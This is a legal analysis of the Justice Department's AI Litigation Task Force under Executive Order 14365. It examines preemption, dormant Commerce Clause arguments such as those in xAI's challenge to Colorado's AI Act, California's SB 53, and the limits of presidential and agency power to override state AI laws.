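# The Legal Theories of the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force and the Limits of Executive Preemption

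## The executive order, the Task Force and how federal law displaces state law

The AI Litigation Task Force is a group of lawyers in the US Department of Justice whose only job is to challenge state laws on artificial intelligence. Attorney General Pam Bondi set it up on January 9, 2026, as President Donald Trump had instructed in Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025. An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch and does not require a vote in Congress. Trump signed this one about five months after the Senate rejected a proposal to block state AI laws. The administration now hopes to achieve some of that proposal's aims through the courts. Its main arguments are that state AI laws burden interstate commerce, that existing federal regulation overrides them, and that some of them force companies to speak.

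### The states legislate, and Congress declines to stop them

State legislatures enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to figures from the tracking firm MultiState reported by S&P Global. *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that at least 38 states had laws on matters such as AI accountability, transparency or bias by the time the Task Force began work. Two state laws come up constantly in the federal debate: Colorado's AI Act, which targets discrimination by automated systems, and New York's RAISE Act, which imposes transparency and audit duties on developers of large general-purpose models.

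The administration complains that a company selling one model across the country has to follow up to fifty rulebooks. The burden is smaller than the number of laws suggests, because most of the 2025 laws address narrow, specific harms. MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025) found only 26 with broad mandates for the private sector. Even so, one law in a big market can shape a product sold everywhere. Representatives Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy argued in a letter to the Commerce Department, which the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans published, that New York's RAISE Act makes one state a "de facto national regulator".

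In 2025, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). Senator Ted Cruz of Texas championed the moratorium in the Senate, but the Senate voted 99–1 on July 1, 2025 to remove it from the bill.

The vote shows that almost no senator would defend a ban on state laws with no federal rules to replace them. It is much weaker evidence that the Senate opposes national rules as such. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee led the effort to strip the moratorium, but in March 2026 she released her own draft bill to override conflicting state laws, which Andy Jung describes in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (WLF, 2026), a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation. Rejecting the moratorium also left existing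 law unchanged.

In November 2025 Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI. The order followed a month later.

### The text of the order

Trump's order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens with three complaints about state regulation. He argues that a patchwork of state rules is hard on start-ups, that some states push developers to build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some states regulate beyond their own borders. His example of the second is Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which he says may force a model to give false results. These are policy complaints, though the third is close to a legal one. State laws normally differ in a federal system, and inconvenience alone doesn't make those differences unlawful.

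Trump also writes that his administration must act "with the Congress" to create a national standard, and he presents the rest of the order as a stopgap until one exists.

Section 2 is a single sentence of policy: the United States will sustain its "global AI dominance through a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". Everything after it leans on that sentence. The Task Force must challenge state laws "inconsistent with" the policy, and the Commerce Department must list onerous laws that "conflict with" it. But inconsistency with a president's policy is no reason for a judge to strike down a state law. It is a way of choosing targets. Having chosen one, the Task Force still has to find a legal ground, and the order names different grounds in different places:

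| Section | Who must act | Task | Deadline | Legal ground in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Create the Task Force | 30 days | Interstate commerce; preemption by existing federal regulations; "otherwise unlawful" |
| 4 | Commerce Department | Publish a list of onerous state AI laws | 90 days | First Amendment "or any other provision of the Constitution" |
| 5 | Commerce Department; all agencies | Deny some broadband money to listed states; review other grants | 90 days for the broadband notice | None |
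| 6 | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard | 90 days after the list appears | Preemption by a possible new federal standard |
| 7 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Issue a policy statement on AI and deception | 90 days | Preemption by the FTC Act |
| 8 | Two White House advisers | Draft legislation | None | Preemption by a future statute |

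Section 3's list of grounds is open-ended because it is introduced by the word "including". The last item covers any law that is "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment", which lets the department plead any theory it chooses. The preemption item is narrower, since it covers only *existing* federal regulations.

The order mentions the First Amendment only once, in section 4, which directs the Commerce Department to identify laws that may unconstitutionally compel AI developers or deployers to disclose information, along with laws that require models to "alter their truthful outputs". Section 3, which covers the Task Force, does not name compelled speech as a ground for its challenges, so descriptions that say it does are wrong. The Task Force can still take up free-speech claims, because they fit under "otherwise unlawful" and because section 3 allows it to take up laws from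 the Commerce list "if appropriate". Evans and his colleagues confused the sections in the opposite direction when they told Commerce that the president wanted state laws checked for their effect on interstate commerce, a phrase missing from section 4.

The money in section 5 comes from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD), through which the federal government pays states to extend internet service. States with listed laws would lose their "non-deployment" funds, which are for purposes other than building networks, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". All other agencies must consider whether they can attach similar conditions to their discretionary grants. A state that already has an offending law could keep such a grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while it receives the money, and no court would need to rule on the law.

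Trump required the FCC only to start a proceeding to decide whether to adopt a reporting standard that overrides state laws. The FTC, however, "must explain the circumstances" in which its statute preempts state laws requiring changes to truthful outputs, which implies that such circumstances exist.

Section 8 calls for a proposed federal statute that would override state AI laws but exempt those on child safety, on computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), and on a state's own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions limit only the proposal to Congress, although The Next Web (2026) reported them as exemptions from preemption under the order generally. Section 3 doesn't stop the Task Force from suing over a child-safety law. The White House did say that it wouldn't target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, according to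 the Associated Press report *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026). That statement concerns enforcement priorities, which the administration could change without amending the order.

### The January memo and the missing list

Bondi's memo, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), is short and mostly quotes the order. It makes the Attorney General or a designee the chair and the Associate Attorney General the vice chair. The other members come from the offices of the Deputy and Associate Attorneys General, the Civil Division, and the Office of the Solicitor General, which argues the government's cases in the Supreme Court. Bondi has since left, and in early December 2026 Todd Blanche was Attorney General and Stanley Woodward was Associate Attorney General. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task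 Force*, took the senior membership as a sign that the department would treat these cases as constitutional matters rather than routine regulatory disputes.

Bondi's memo adds no new legal grounds. She repeated the three in section 3 of the executive order but left out the words about the Attorney General's judgment. She did not mention the First Amendment or the Commerce Department's list.

The department now has a second AI task force with a confusingly similar name. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reported that the department launched the Super Intelligence Task Force in November 2026 to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. Its role is to pursue people and companies that misuse AI, not to challenge state laws. On December 3, in coordination with the new task force, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on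 how prosecutors will judge corporate compliance programs.

The Commerce list was due on March 11, 2026. The Next Web reported in April that Commerce had published it on time and had flagged laws in Colorado, California and New York, but this is almost certainly a mistake. Five days later, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that the department had neither completed nor announced the list, and on June 22 Jung, in his WLF commentary, found it still unpublished. What happened after that is less clear.

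The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, said on September 4 that further guidance on non-deployment funds was not coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). About $21 billion remained in the whole program. At the end of that month, a bipartisan group of senators was still pressing for the guidance (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). The delay is only indirect evidence that the list is missing too, but it left states waiting to learn how they could use the money the order threatens.

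The Task Force can sue despite the delay, because the Commerce list is only one possible source of targets under section 3. Baker Botts described a sequence in which Commerce must first refer a law, the department then sues, and a court then grants an injunction, but section 3 contains no referral step. In April 2026, without waiting for a referral, the department joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law. The delay does affect the FCC, whose deadline starts to run only when the list appears.

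### Preemption and the Supremacy Clause

The Supremacy Clause in Article VI makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land", and state judges must follow them over conflicting state law. Regulations that a federal agency validly issues under a statute have the same effect. When valid federal law displaces a state law, lawyers call it preemption.

Express preemption is the simple case, because Congress writes it into the statute. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also barred states from regulating airline prices, routes and services, so a state can't cap fares on flights out of its own airports.

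Without such a clause, courts sometimes infer that federal law displaces state law. In field preemption, federal law covers a subject so completely that states may not legislate on it at all, even with laws that agree with the federal ones. Arizona made it a state crime for foreign nationals to fail to carry their federal registration papers, which was already a federal offence. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the provision because only the federal government may regulate the registration of foreign nationals.

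Conflict preemption requires an actual conflict between state and federal law. In some cases, nobody could obey both. Federal rules require a generic drug to carry the same label as the brand-name version, so in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) the Court held that patients could not use state law to demand a stronger warning from the generic's maker. In other cases, people can obey both laws, but the state law interferes with what Congress was trying to do. In June 1996 Massachusetts restricted state purchases from companies doing business in Burma, and about three months later Congress gave the president flexible control over sanctions on that country. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) the Court ruled that the state law undercut that control.

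These examples all start from a federal statute or a regulation made under one, and the policy sentence in section 2 of the order is neither. Congress has passed no statute that expressly displaces state AI laws as a class, so the Task Force will usually have to argue for implied preemption, using federal rules that agencies mostly wrote for other purposes. Baker Botts notes that Congress chose uniformity for airlines, whereas the administration is seeking it for AI through lawsuits and coordination inside the executive branch.

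The interstate-commerce and free-speech arguments avoid this difficulty, which is probably part of their appeal. They rest directly on the Constitution, so a state law that violates the First Amendment is invalid whether or not any federal agency has regulated AI.

### State laws stay in force in the meantime

Neither the order nor the Task Force suspends any state law. The law firm Taft notes in *Executive Order 14365* that the order overturns no existing or proposed state AI law. A company covered by such a law has to keep complying until a court blocks enforcement, the state changes the law or agrees not to enforce it, or Congress overrides it. A company that stops earlier takes the risk that a lawsuit brought by someone else will fail.

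A court can halt enforcement of a law while a case proceeds by granting a preliminary injunction. The side requesting one must ordinarily show that it will probably win, that it will suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, and that fairness and the public interest favor granting it. The Task Force would have to make this showing separately for each state law it challenges. For this reason, Jung, who favors a national standard, thinks litigation alone cannot stop states from regulating AI. He adds that the department faces a harder task in suits it brings by itself than in Colorado, where a private company had already sued.

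Congress could displace many state laws at once, and in March 2026 the White House asked it to. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan offered a bipartisan House draft that would have preempted state regulation aimed at the development of AI models for three years. It would not have preempted state laws of general application or those governing how people deploy and use AI systems. Key members of both parties attacked the draft within days. Meanwhile, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that state legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025.

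## Burdens on interstate commerce: the dormant Commerce Clause argument

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred from that grant that states may not discriminate against interstate commerce or unduly burden it, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause. The Senate's vote against the moratorium doesn't weaken arguments based on this doctrine, because Congress can permit states to burden interstate commerce only through a clearly worded statute, and the Senate voted only to delete a clause from a bill.

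Applied to AI, the argument has three premises:

1. A developer trains a model once and sells it across the whole country.
2. When state rules differ, the developer must either pay for state-by-state changes or follow the strictest state's rule everywhere.
3. A state law with that effect is unconstitutional even if Congress has done nothing.

The first premise is nearly true of training but much less true of the products companies build on a trained model. The second depends on which law is at issue. The third is wrong as stated, because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that had this kind of effect on pig farmers. Anyone making the argument today needs a narrower version.

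### Discrimination, extraterritoriality and balancing

Discrimination against out-of-state businesses is the surest ground for striking down a state law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023), courts will generally strike down a law that clearly favors local businesses unless the state shows that it is narrowly tailored to a legitimate purpose and that no neutral rule would serve that purpose. This ground is of little use against AI laws. Even Ramaswamy and Perault, who are among the strongest advocates of the commerce argument, accept in *The Evidence Gap* (2026) that states rarely design these laws to treat outsiders worse.

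Extraterritoriality is the objection that a state is controlling conduct outside its borders. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that delayed corporate takeover bids and could apply even to a deal that affected no Illinois shareholder.

Laws that treat in-state and out-of-state businesses alike face the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which upholds them unless their burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". The company in that case grew cantaloupes in Parker, Arizona, and trucked them 31 miles to its packing sheds in Blythe, California. An Arizona official ordered it to crate the melons before they left the state, which would have required a new packing plant costing about $200,000. Arizona wanted buyers to know that the high-quality fruit was grown there. Justice Potter Stewart's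 opinion for the Court assumed that this interest was legitimate but found it far too slight to justify making the company build the plant.

The word "clearly" favors the states, since a burden somewhat larger than the benefit isn't enough to strike down a law. The facts of *Pike* were also unusually good for the company. Stewart noted that the Court was especially suspicious of laws requiring a business to do work in the state that could be done more efficiently elsewhere. Colorado, New York and California do not require developers to train their models within the state.

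### Pataki and the borderless internet

The closest precedent for the AI argument is *American Libraries Ass'n v. Pataki*, a 1997 trial court decision. New York had made it a crime to send minors sexual material "harmful to minors" by computer, and librarians, booksellers, internet providers and others sued. An artist testified that he had removed images from his online studio for fear of prosecution. Judge Loretta Preska reasoned that even a Californian showing work to a buyer in Oregon would risk prosecution, because nobody who posted a web page could keep New Yorkers from opening it or know which state a visitor came from.

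Preska issued a preliminary injunction on three grounds. She concluded that New York was regulating conduct that took place wholly outside the state. She also concluded that the law's burden on commerce clearly exceeded its local benefit, partly because the law could do nothing about pornography posted abroad. Finally, she reasoned that only Congress could regulate the internet because, like the railroads, it needed protection from inconsistent state rules.

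The administration's argument about AI models is nearly the same as the reasoning about web pages in *Pataki*. *Pataki* is a trial court ruling and binds no other court, but the federal appeals court that covers Colorado followed it in 1999, when it upheld an injunction against a similar New Mexico law in *ACLU v. Johnson*. Both rulings came long before the Supreme Court took up the pig farmers' case.

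### What the Supreme Court decided about pork

California's Proposition 12, which voters approved in 2018, bans the in-state sale of pork from pigs kept in spaces too small to turn around in, wherever the farm is. California imports most of its pork, so out-of-state farmers bear most of the cost of compliance. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the farmers asked for an "almost per se" rule against state laws that in practice control commerce in other states.

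All nine justices rejected the farmers' rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, read the older extraterritoriality cases as concerning deliberate discrimination, such as laws that stopped outsiders from competing on price. He reasoned that many state laws influence behavior in other states, so the farmers' rule would have put much ordinary legislation in doubt.

The justices divided on *Pike* balancing, disagreeing over whether the farmers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden and whether judges can weigh such a burden against a benefit like the humane treatment of animals. The positions below follow the Congressional Research Service's account.

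| Justices | Substantial burden plausibly alleged? | Can judges do the weighing? | Result favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss the case |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes, in at least some cases | Dismiss the case |
| Barrett | Yes | No | Dismiss the case |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send it back to the lower court |

Five justices saw a substantial burden on interstate commerce, and six thought courts could weigh such burdens against a law's benefits, but only four held both views, so the farmers lost. The split gives challengers to AI laws some encouragement. The Congressional Research Service concluded that future challengers will need to allege discrimination before a court weighs burdens against benefits. That conclusion seems too strong, since the six justices who kept the balancing test also refused to limit it to discriminatory laws.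 But the Court called for "extreme caution" before striking down a law that voters or legislators had adopted, and lower courts have good reason to follow that guidance.

The justices did not decide what happens when two states impose requirements that actually conflict, a question that matters more for AI than it did for pork. A farmer who meets California's standard can sell the same pork in any other state. A developer would be in a much worse position, and have a much stronger case, if one state ordered it to include something in a model's answers and another ordered it to leave the same thing out.

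### What remains of the extraterritoriality objection

*Ross* left some of the extraterritoriality doctrine in place. Gorsuch distinguished *Edgar* as a case about a state directly regulating deals between people with no connection to that state. States still can't tie their own prices to prices charged elsewhere, according to a law firm's memo in the American Innovators Network's *AIN Outlines Constitutional Guardrails to Protect Little Tech*. In 2025 a federal appeals court went a little further in *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison*, striking down Minnesota's control of the prices drug makers charged wholesalers because those sales took place outside Minnesota.

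So the useful distinction is between regulating an out-of-state transaction and regulating an in-state sale in a way that changes what happens elsewhere. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed against Colorado's AI Act in April, tries to put the law on the wrong side of that line. The company argues that the act applies wherever an AI system affects a Colorado resident, even if the developer, the user and the resident are all somewhere else. It adds that it is a Nevada company with headquarters in California and no office in Colorado. It also pleads a separate *Pike* claim. (The department's own complaint in the case, as Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* describes it, alleges a violation of equal protection.)

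The act's application to Coloradans who are outside Colorado is open to challenge, and a judge might narrow it. The rest of the claim is weaker. xAI says it counts as a "developer" under the act because it does business in Colorado, where its chatbot Grok has many registered users. That puts it in roughly the same position as an Iowa farmer who sells pork in California. The court stayed enforcement of the act at both sides' request before any judge had ruled on these claims, HR Dive reported.

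Other parts of the Constitution may offer a way around *Ross*. Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested in his separate opinion that laws like Proposition 12 may conflict with the limits on state import duties, the ban on treating citizens of other states worse, or the duty to respect other states' laws. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues similarly in *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) that some state AI laws may breach a ban on extraterritorial legislation that has several constitutional sources. xAI pleads a similar theory, which it calls "horizontal separation of powers". But no other justice joined Kavanaugh's opinion, and Frazier acknowledged in footnotes to his House committee testimony that scholars have doubts about the doctrine.

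### Locating a user and changing a model

*Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, disputes the argument's factual premise. It argues that *Pataki* did not make state regulation of the internet unconstitutional as such, because Preska's ruling depended on publishers in 1997 being unable to tell where their readers were. Websites now can, and the essay presents *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), which upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages, as the Supreme Court's recognition of the change. If companies can tailor a service state by state, burdens that once looked excessive may now be incidental.

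This is largely right about *Pataki*, although Preska's third ground, that the internet needs uniform rules, would not disappear just because websites could sort visitors by state. Websites can now do that sorting, which Preska found impossible. In 2024 Pornhub blocked visitors from Texas rather than check their ages under the law at issue in *Paxton*.

The essay relies too heavily on *Paxton*, a First Amendment case in which the justices did not decide whether Texas had burdened interstate commerce. The Court did contrast today's internet with the "then-nascent" one of its earlier cases, but the essay doesn't cite the opinion for its list of tools for state-by-state compliance, such as geolocation and switching features on and off. A judge could cite *Paxton* to support a fact about technology, but not as precedent on the dormant Commerce Clause.

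A bigger difference between AI models and the web pages in *Pataki* is that knowing a user's location doesn't always help a developer comply with state law. If a company knows that a user is in Colorado, it can show that user a notice, turn off a feature or run answers through an extra filter. Companies can do all of this after training, and already do much of it for users in different countries. But if a state demands a change in what the model has learned, the developer would have to build, test and maintain a second version, or give everyone the version that satisfies the strictest state. Developers can make a second version by adjusting an existing model, which takes far less computing than training from scratch, but it would still cost far more than a pop-up notice.

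Geolocation doesn't help a developer that lets anyone download its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work. The developer can't see where people run the copies, so the facts of 1997 still hold in its case.

### The investor's case

Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) give the fullest defense of the commerce argument in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*. Both work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and so has money at stake. They argue that states should police harmful uses of AI within their borders, such as fraud and discrimination, and leave the regulation of model development to Congress.

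Perault and Ramaswamy's best point starts from *Ross*, where Gorsuch thought that pork producers could convert all their farms, keep a separate line of pigs for California, or stop selling there. They argue that small AI developers often have none of these choices. A developer of an open model can't keep it out of New York, even by forbidding its use there, because a stranger can deploy it anyway. A company can't publish a safety policy that covers only one state. And a company whose chatbot is free can't pass the cost of compliance on to customers by raising the price. They also think the benefits of such laws are small, because bills such as New York's RAISE Act, which was still awaiting the governor's decision when they wrote, require paperwork that a careless or malicious developer could complete while selling a dangerous product.

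The point about exit is strong for open models but weak for most others. A company that runs its model on its own servers and requires customers to log in can refuse customers from a given state, as Pornhub did. Leaving California or New York would be expensive, but Gorsuch included giving up a big market among the pork producers' choices. They concede that a judge might see giving away a chatbot as a company's preferred way of doing business, which the dormant Commerce Clause does not protect.

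Some of their supporting details are wrong or weak. They write that Colorado's act isn't limited to conduct or sales in the state, yet xAI's complaint shows that it applies only to developers that do business there. They cite an official estimate that a California bill, AB 1018, might cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but that figure is for California's own local agencies, so it is a poor measure of the burden on other states. They also overstate the support for each side in *Ross*. They report that a majority found the burden on pork producers insufficient, when only four justices did. They also say that Chief Justice John Roberts and three colleagues voted to invalidate Proposition 12, when those four would have sent the case back to the lower court to reconsider.

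The law firm Manatt expects the states to do well in practice. According to Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War*, the *Pike* test favors challengers in theory, but the outcome depends on the facts, and judges routinely defer to states that can plausibly present a law as protecting consumers, civil rights or public safety.

### California's SB 53 under each test

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, is a good test of the theory because it regulates developers directly. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure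 more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish risk summaries when they release a new model, send a state emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days.

A discrimination claim against SB 53 would fail because the law's thresholds depend on computing power and revenue, not on where a developer is based. Several of the biggest developers are Californian, so much of the burden falls on in-state companies. SB 53 also places its heaviest duties on large companies, whereas Perault and Ramaswamy's general concern is that large in-state companies will use regulation to fend off smaller rivals.

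The extraterritoriality claim is harder for California to answer. Proposition 12 applies to pork sold in the state, but the definitions in SB 53 contain no such link. Read literally, they would require a Texas company that trains a model in Texas and uses it only in its own offices to file reports about the model with California. That reach resembles that of the Illinois law in *Edgar*. However, it's hard to think of a developer with $500 million in revenue and no business in California, and a company that does sell models there would have a much weaker claim. California's courts also presume that state statutes don't govern conduct outside the state unless the legislature clearly meant them to. A successful challenge would therefore most likely lead to a narrower reading of the law.

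The *Pike* claim has a factual problem, because the legislature found in the statute itself that the major developers already publish such frameworks voluntarily. A legislative finding isn't proof, but anyone can check this one on the companies' websites. If a company already writes the document, the law's added burden is having to meet California's specifications and being legally bound by its own promises. Being legally bound is a real burden, and it might push companies toward vaguer promises, but it would be very hard to measure in dollars.

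The cost of compliance doesn't necessarily grow with each state that passes a similar law. A safety framework can't cover only California, so the same framework can serve every state that requires one, as long as no state requires something that another forbids. SB 53 also lets California accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own, if a suitable one ever exists.

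California's evidence of benefit is thin too. Nobody has shown how many catastrophes a published framework prevents. But the challenger has to prove that the burden is clearly excessive, and when neither side can show much, the law survives. On what is publicly known, SB 53 would probably withstand a general challenge under all of these tests. (Whether California may compel the disclosures at all is a separate First Amendment question.)

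### The evidence a court would need

*Ross* gives a rough idea of scale. The pork producers pointed to a cost increase of 9.2%, or $290 million to $348 million in total, by Perault and Ramaswamy's account of Roberts's opinion. Those were allegations, which the justices had to accept as true at that stage, and the producers still lost. A challenger to an AI law who wants a preliminary injunction has to bring evidence, as the plaintiffs in *Pataki* did. For a law that treats everyone alike, the useful evidence would include:

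- Testimony from engineers on which duties the company can meet with a notice, a filter or an account setting, and which would require a different model. For the latter, the court would want the cost of a second version and any loss in quality.
- The total cost of compliance and the share that falls outside the state, after subtracting what the company already spends on the same work.
- What it would take to leave the state, including how well the company can block users there and what happens to copies of the model it doesn't control.
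- Two named state laws that a single model or document can't satisfy at once. A count of state AI laws doesn't show this.
- A less burdensome rule that would protect the state's residents about as well.

Little of this evidence exists, and Ramaswamy and Perault admit that judges deciding these cases have "almost nothing to work with". They want states to publish cost and benefit estimates with their AI bills, and the White House's regulatory review office to do the same for laws the administration considers excessive. They also expected the Commerce Department to assess burdens when compiling its overdue list of onerous laws.

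Better estimates of costs and benefits would not fully settle whether a law's burden is "clearly excessive". Ramaswamy and Perault themselves ask whether $2 of cost for every $1 of benefit would meet that standard, or $3, or $4, and the case law contains no answer. Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett would add that a company's compliance costs cannot be weighed against a moral or safety interest that a state's voters have chosen to protect.

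## Preemption by federal regulation, and what a president or agency can do without Congress

Preemption requires a valid federal law. Without an AI statute from Congress, the administration has to rely on the president's order, a regulation that an agency issues under power Congress gave it, or an agency's policy statement about what an existing statute means. The order cannot preempt state law on its own. A regulation can override state law, but no agency has general power to regulate AI models. A policy statement has no legal force beyond the statute it interprets, so judges will ask whether the interpretation is right.

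### What a president can do alone

In April 1952, with a strike about to close the steel mills during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize them. The Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black reasoned that a president's power to issue an order must come from a statute or the Constitution, and Truman could point to neither. In a framework that courts still use, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will.

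An order that tried to cancel state AI laws would fall somewhere in the lower half of Jackson's scale. After the Senate's 99–1 vote, Republicans dropped a similar proposal from a defense bill in December 2025, shortly before Trump signed his executive order. Because Congress rejected these proposals without passing a law against them, a judge might treat it as silent rather than opposed. But the justices in *Youngstown* gave weight to Congress's refusal, five years earlier, to grant the power Truman claimed.

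*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) is closer to the AI dispute because the president was trying to override state law. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States owed 51 Mexican prisoners a fresh review of their cases because it had failed to tell them they could contact their consulate. President George W. Bush sent his attorney general a memorandum declaring that state courts would comply. Texas refused to reopen the case of José Medellín, who was on death row, because its own rules limited repeat petitions. The Supreme Court sided with Texas. Bush needed Congress to turn the treaty obligation into law that bound the states, even though nobody in the case disputed the obligation, and Trump's AI policy doesn't have a treaty to support it.

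The best precedent for the administration is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). California had required insurers doing business there to disclose the policies they sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their families make claims. President Clinton had negotiated an agreement with Germany on a fund to pay such claims. The Supreme Court struck down the California law 5–4 for interfering with the president's foreign policy, although no statute or agreement expressly displaced the law.

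Like the law in *Garamendi*, California's SB 53 is a disclosure law that reaches well beyond the state, and Trump describes AI as a contest with foreign rivals. But Clinton had an agreement with another government, and presidents had been settling claims against foreign countries for some two centuries with Congress's acquiescence. In *Medellín* the Court described cases like *Garamendi* as covering a narrow set of circumstances, those involving agreements to settle such claims. Trump's order doesn't carry out any agreement. If he signed one on, say, how countries report AI accidents, and a state law conflicted with it, the argument for preemption would be stronger.

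### The defense that the order only directs lawsuits

Trump's order can survive all three cases because it doesn't purport to cancel any state law. Section 3 directs government lawyers to file suits, which judges will decide. Presidents routinely direct litigation, and *Arizona v. United States* itself began with the Justice Department suing a state. A defender of the order can therefore agree with Alan Butler, head of the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), who wrote that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

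The Harvard Law Review essay discussed earlier accepts that the Task Force may look at first like ordinary litigation. It objects that the power to sue doesn't include the power to make law, and that the department must base its enforcement actions on statutes. The first objection is right and doesn't conflict with the defense. The second goes too far, since the federal government can also sue on constitutional grounds. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), it won unanimously against a state workers' compensation law that discriminated against the federal government and its contractors. But that suit protected the government's own operations. It is less settled whether the department may sue by itself over burdens on private AI companies.

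The defense works for section 3 of the order, but it works less well for the funding threat and the instruction to the FTC, which put pressure on states and companies before any judge has ruled.

The administration needs congressional authorization to carry out the funding threat because Congress controls federal spending. As the Harvard Law Review essay explains, a condition on a grant must be authorized by Congress, relate to the purpose of the program, and be clear enough for states to know what they are accepting. A federal appeals court applied the same principle in *San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), ruling that the president could not withhold grants from "sanctuary" cities without congressional authorization. The administration would therefore have to find authority for its AI condition in the 2021 statute that created the BEAD broadband program. Even if that statute gives officials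 some discretion over the leftover money, they would have to explain how a state's rules for chatbots or hiring software relate to internet access. Trump's drafters seem to have seen the problem, since they limited the penalty to what federal law allows.

### Agency regulations and the FCC

Regulations are a much better route to preemption, where an agency has the power to make them. The Transportation Department once let carmakers choose among several kinds of passenger protection so that airbags would arrive gradually. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled that a driver injured in a 1987 Honda couldn't use local tort law to argue that the car should have had an airbag. The claim would have undone the choice the department had deliberately given manufacturers.

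The Supreme Court limited agency preemption in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). The FCC had tried to dictate how states calculated depreciation on telephone equipment when setting local phone rates. Justice William Brennan wrote that an agency has no power to act, let alone override a state's law, until Congress grants it. Congress had specifically left local rates to the states.

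Some existing federal rules pass this test for particular uses of AI. Congress has barred states from adding safety requirements to those the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) imposes on medical devices, and the Court applied that bar to a heart catheter in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). A state law requiring changes to an AI diagnostic tool might be preempted for the same reason, if the tool had been through the FDA's full approval process. Most AI devices go through a lighter review, which gives their makers much less protection from state law. Relying on the FDA's rules in this way is a reasonable use of the order's phrase "existing Federal regulations", but it wouldn't help a company that wants to avoid publishing a safety framework for a general-purpose model.

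Before Trump signed the order, the FCC had already raised state AI laws in an inquiry into obstacles to building wireline networks. A group of state attorneys general and EPIC filed replies in that inquiry in December 2025. Section 6 of the order calls for a separate proceeding, and its deadline still depends on the overdue Commerce list. In late November 2026, Broadband Breakfast reviewed the main federal attempts to override state AI laws and listed the order, a White House framework for legislation and the FTC's proposal, but no FCC disclosure standard.

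The bigger problem is the FCC's authority. The Communications Act gives the FCC power over communication by wire and radio, including telephone service, broadcasting and cable. Section 253 of the act lets it override state rules that in effect prohibit a company from offering telecommunications service. The FCC might be able to use that power against a state AI law that stopped a phone company from managing its network. The FCC also ruled in 2024 that the federal robocall statute covers robocalls using AI-generated voices. Both powers concern calls and networks, and nothing in either suggests that Congress put the FCC in charge of what AI developers must disclose about their models.

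The FCC also sought national uniformity in 2018, when it gave up its claim to regulate broadband like telephone service and tried to stop states from passing their own net neutrality rules. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court threw out that blanket ban, reasoning that the FCC cannot preempt state rules where it lacks the power to regulate.

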